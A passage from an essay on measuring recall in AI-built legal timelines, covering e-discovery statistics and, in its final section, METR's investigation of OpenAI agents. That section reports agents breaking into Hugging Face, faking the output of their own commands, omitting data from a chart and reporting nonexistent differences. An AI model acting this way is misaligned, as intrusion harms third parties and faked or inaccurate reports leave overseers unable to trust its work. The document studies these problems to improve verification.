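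Roitblat (2021), in *FOMO*, also ran a much larger test on almost 12 million web pages that a commercial system had sorted into 64 categories. He shuffled the pages 2,000 times and counted how many he had to go through to find at least one from every category. In 95% of the shuffles, he needed 18.4% of the pages or fewer.

Neither result shows much about events that only one document records. The rarest topic made up 0.24% of the posts, or about four posts. If the software misses 19% of posts at random, it has about a 0.13% chance of missing all four, so the experiment was almost certain to find every topic. A search with 80% recall has a 20% chance of missing an event that appears in one document, a 4% chance if it appears in two, and a 0.8% chance if it appears in three. If 50 material events each appear in only one document, the search will miss about ten of them.

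Roitblat also calculates the chance that a fact appears only in the relevant documents a search missed. Suppose a search finds 100,000 relevant documents and misses 25,000. If none of the 100,000 contains a particular fact, the fact is probably in fewer than 1 in 33,000 relevant documents. A fact at exactly that rate has a 5% chance of being absent from the found documents and a 53% chance of being in at least one missed document. Multiplying the two gives 2.6%.

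Buchanan and colleagues object that 2.6% is the chance of missing one fact. If 100 facts each had a 2.6% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one would be 93%. They also point out that the chance for a single fact can be higher than 2.6%, and put it at 14% for a somewhat rarer fact. The 14% seems to come from a calculation error, and the correct figure is about 8%. Even 8% is lower than the 20% above, because Roitblat's model allows for the possibility that no document contains a rare fact.

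Buchanan and colleagues also simulated software that favours documents resembling those it has already found. With 300 facts of varying frequency, a set of 10,500 relevant documents typically lacked 70 of the facts. They chose the strength of the bias arbitrarily, so the simulation shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is. Roitblat (2019), in *Further Discussion on FOMO*, replied that nobody had evidence of such a bias, that by "fact" he meant something closer to a topic, and that 300 was a reasonable number for a case. Lawyers had often told him that they could prove any case with fewer than a dozen documents. If that is true, one missing document can matter a great deal.

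Lawyers who hand documents over tend to agree with Roitblat. Keeling and Buschbacher (2019), in a paper also titled *FOMO and eDiscovery*, say that the rejected documents rarely, if ever, contain anything significant. Roitblat is more careful, and accepts that specific facts are rarer than topics and that searches are less likely to find them. His better argument is that the few relevant documents left are expensive to find because they are scattered among a great many irrelevant ones.

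His argument suggests that a timeline with 80% recall will usually cover every main strand of a dispute, such as the negotiations, the delivery and the complaint. That may be enough for a lawyer who is new to the file, but not for one who uses the timeline in place of the record. In the worked example, the timeline included 39 of the 40 much-repeated events but only 12 of the 20 that appeared once. A tester should therefore report recall separately for events that appear on a single page.

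It is unclear how often important facts appear only once in legal records. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* gives a rough indication from medicine. Among the critical details that a scribe could plausibly get wrong, 51.6% appeared more than once in the clinical notes, so nearly half appeared only once. Case files are much longer than clinical notes and repeat their central facts more, especially after lawyers get involved, but people rarely write repeatedly about an event before they know it matters.

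### Tests that researchers have published

Some published methods resemble parts of this test. Farzi and colleagues plan to let users of their deposition prototype add their own facts to the model's list and label some as vital. A lawyer could then enter a list made without seeing the summary, and the software would match its facts to the summary. The prototype works on single transcripts, so someone would still have to draw the sample from a larger record.

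Kumar and colleagues come closer on the scoring. They report recall, the share of events on the human list that match an entry in the model's timeline. They score order and timing only for the matched events, so a timeline that included only the easiest events could do well on timing. They therefore advise reading the scores together.

Zhang and colleagues had no list of events to compare with, and their results suggest why one is needed. A model judge rated the completeness of each timeline from 1 to 5, and the average was 5.00 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.6 alike. A program that counted medical concepts found that Gemini's timelines contained 81% of those in the source, and the other two models' timelines about 75%. The missing concepts are not all omissions, because not every medical term in a hospital summary belongs to an event. Still, the judge's scores did not reflect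 this noticeable difference in coverage. Two clinicians later helped to correct 629 of the 15,891 events, but that 4% error rate covers only events the model had listed, so it doesn't measure omissions.

### How METR checked its reading of the logs

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how sampling works on a record too large for people to read. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, often millions of tokens long. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading and reconstruct what had happened and when.

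To check whether it had all the relevant transcripts, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and had an agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages and the probable author of six more, but couldn't trace the last. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one miss in 100 is compatible with up to about 5% of messages being untraceable. The method works because the board is a separate record of the same events. A lawyer could test a timeline this way by checking whether it includes calls drawn at random from a phone company's log.

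An earlier version of this check had exposed a serious gap in METR's evidence. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took 15 random messages about the attack and found the senders of only three in that set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, and its larger sample suggested that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, and METR substantially expanded and revised its report.

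These checks measured whether the transcripts were complete but did not test whether the agents' account of them was. The investigators relied on spot checks for that, which they found difficult because single messages made little sense without long stretches of context. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which the investigators did not notice for some time, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception also missed agents that had faked the output of their own commands. A later search aimed at tampering found at least 96 successful cases.

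The investigators also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. They compared 20 of these times with exact times from OpenAI. Those that an agent had read from a clock were right to within seconds, and the estimates between those readings were right to within a few minutes. In a larger automated test, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The large errors occurred where few times were known or near the start or end of a transcript. A sample of dates from a legal timeline should likewise include the periods with the fewest dated documents.
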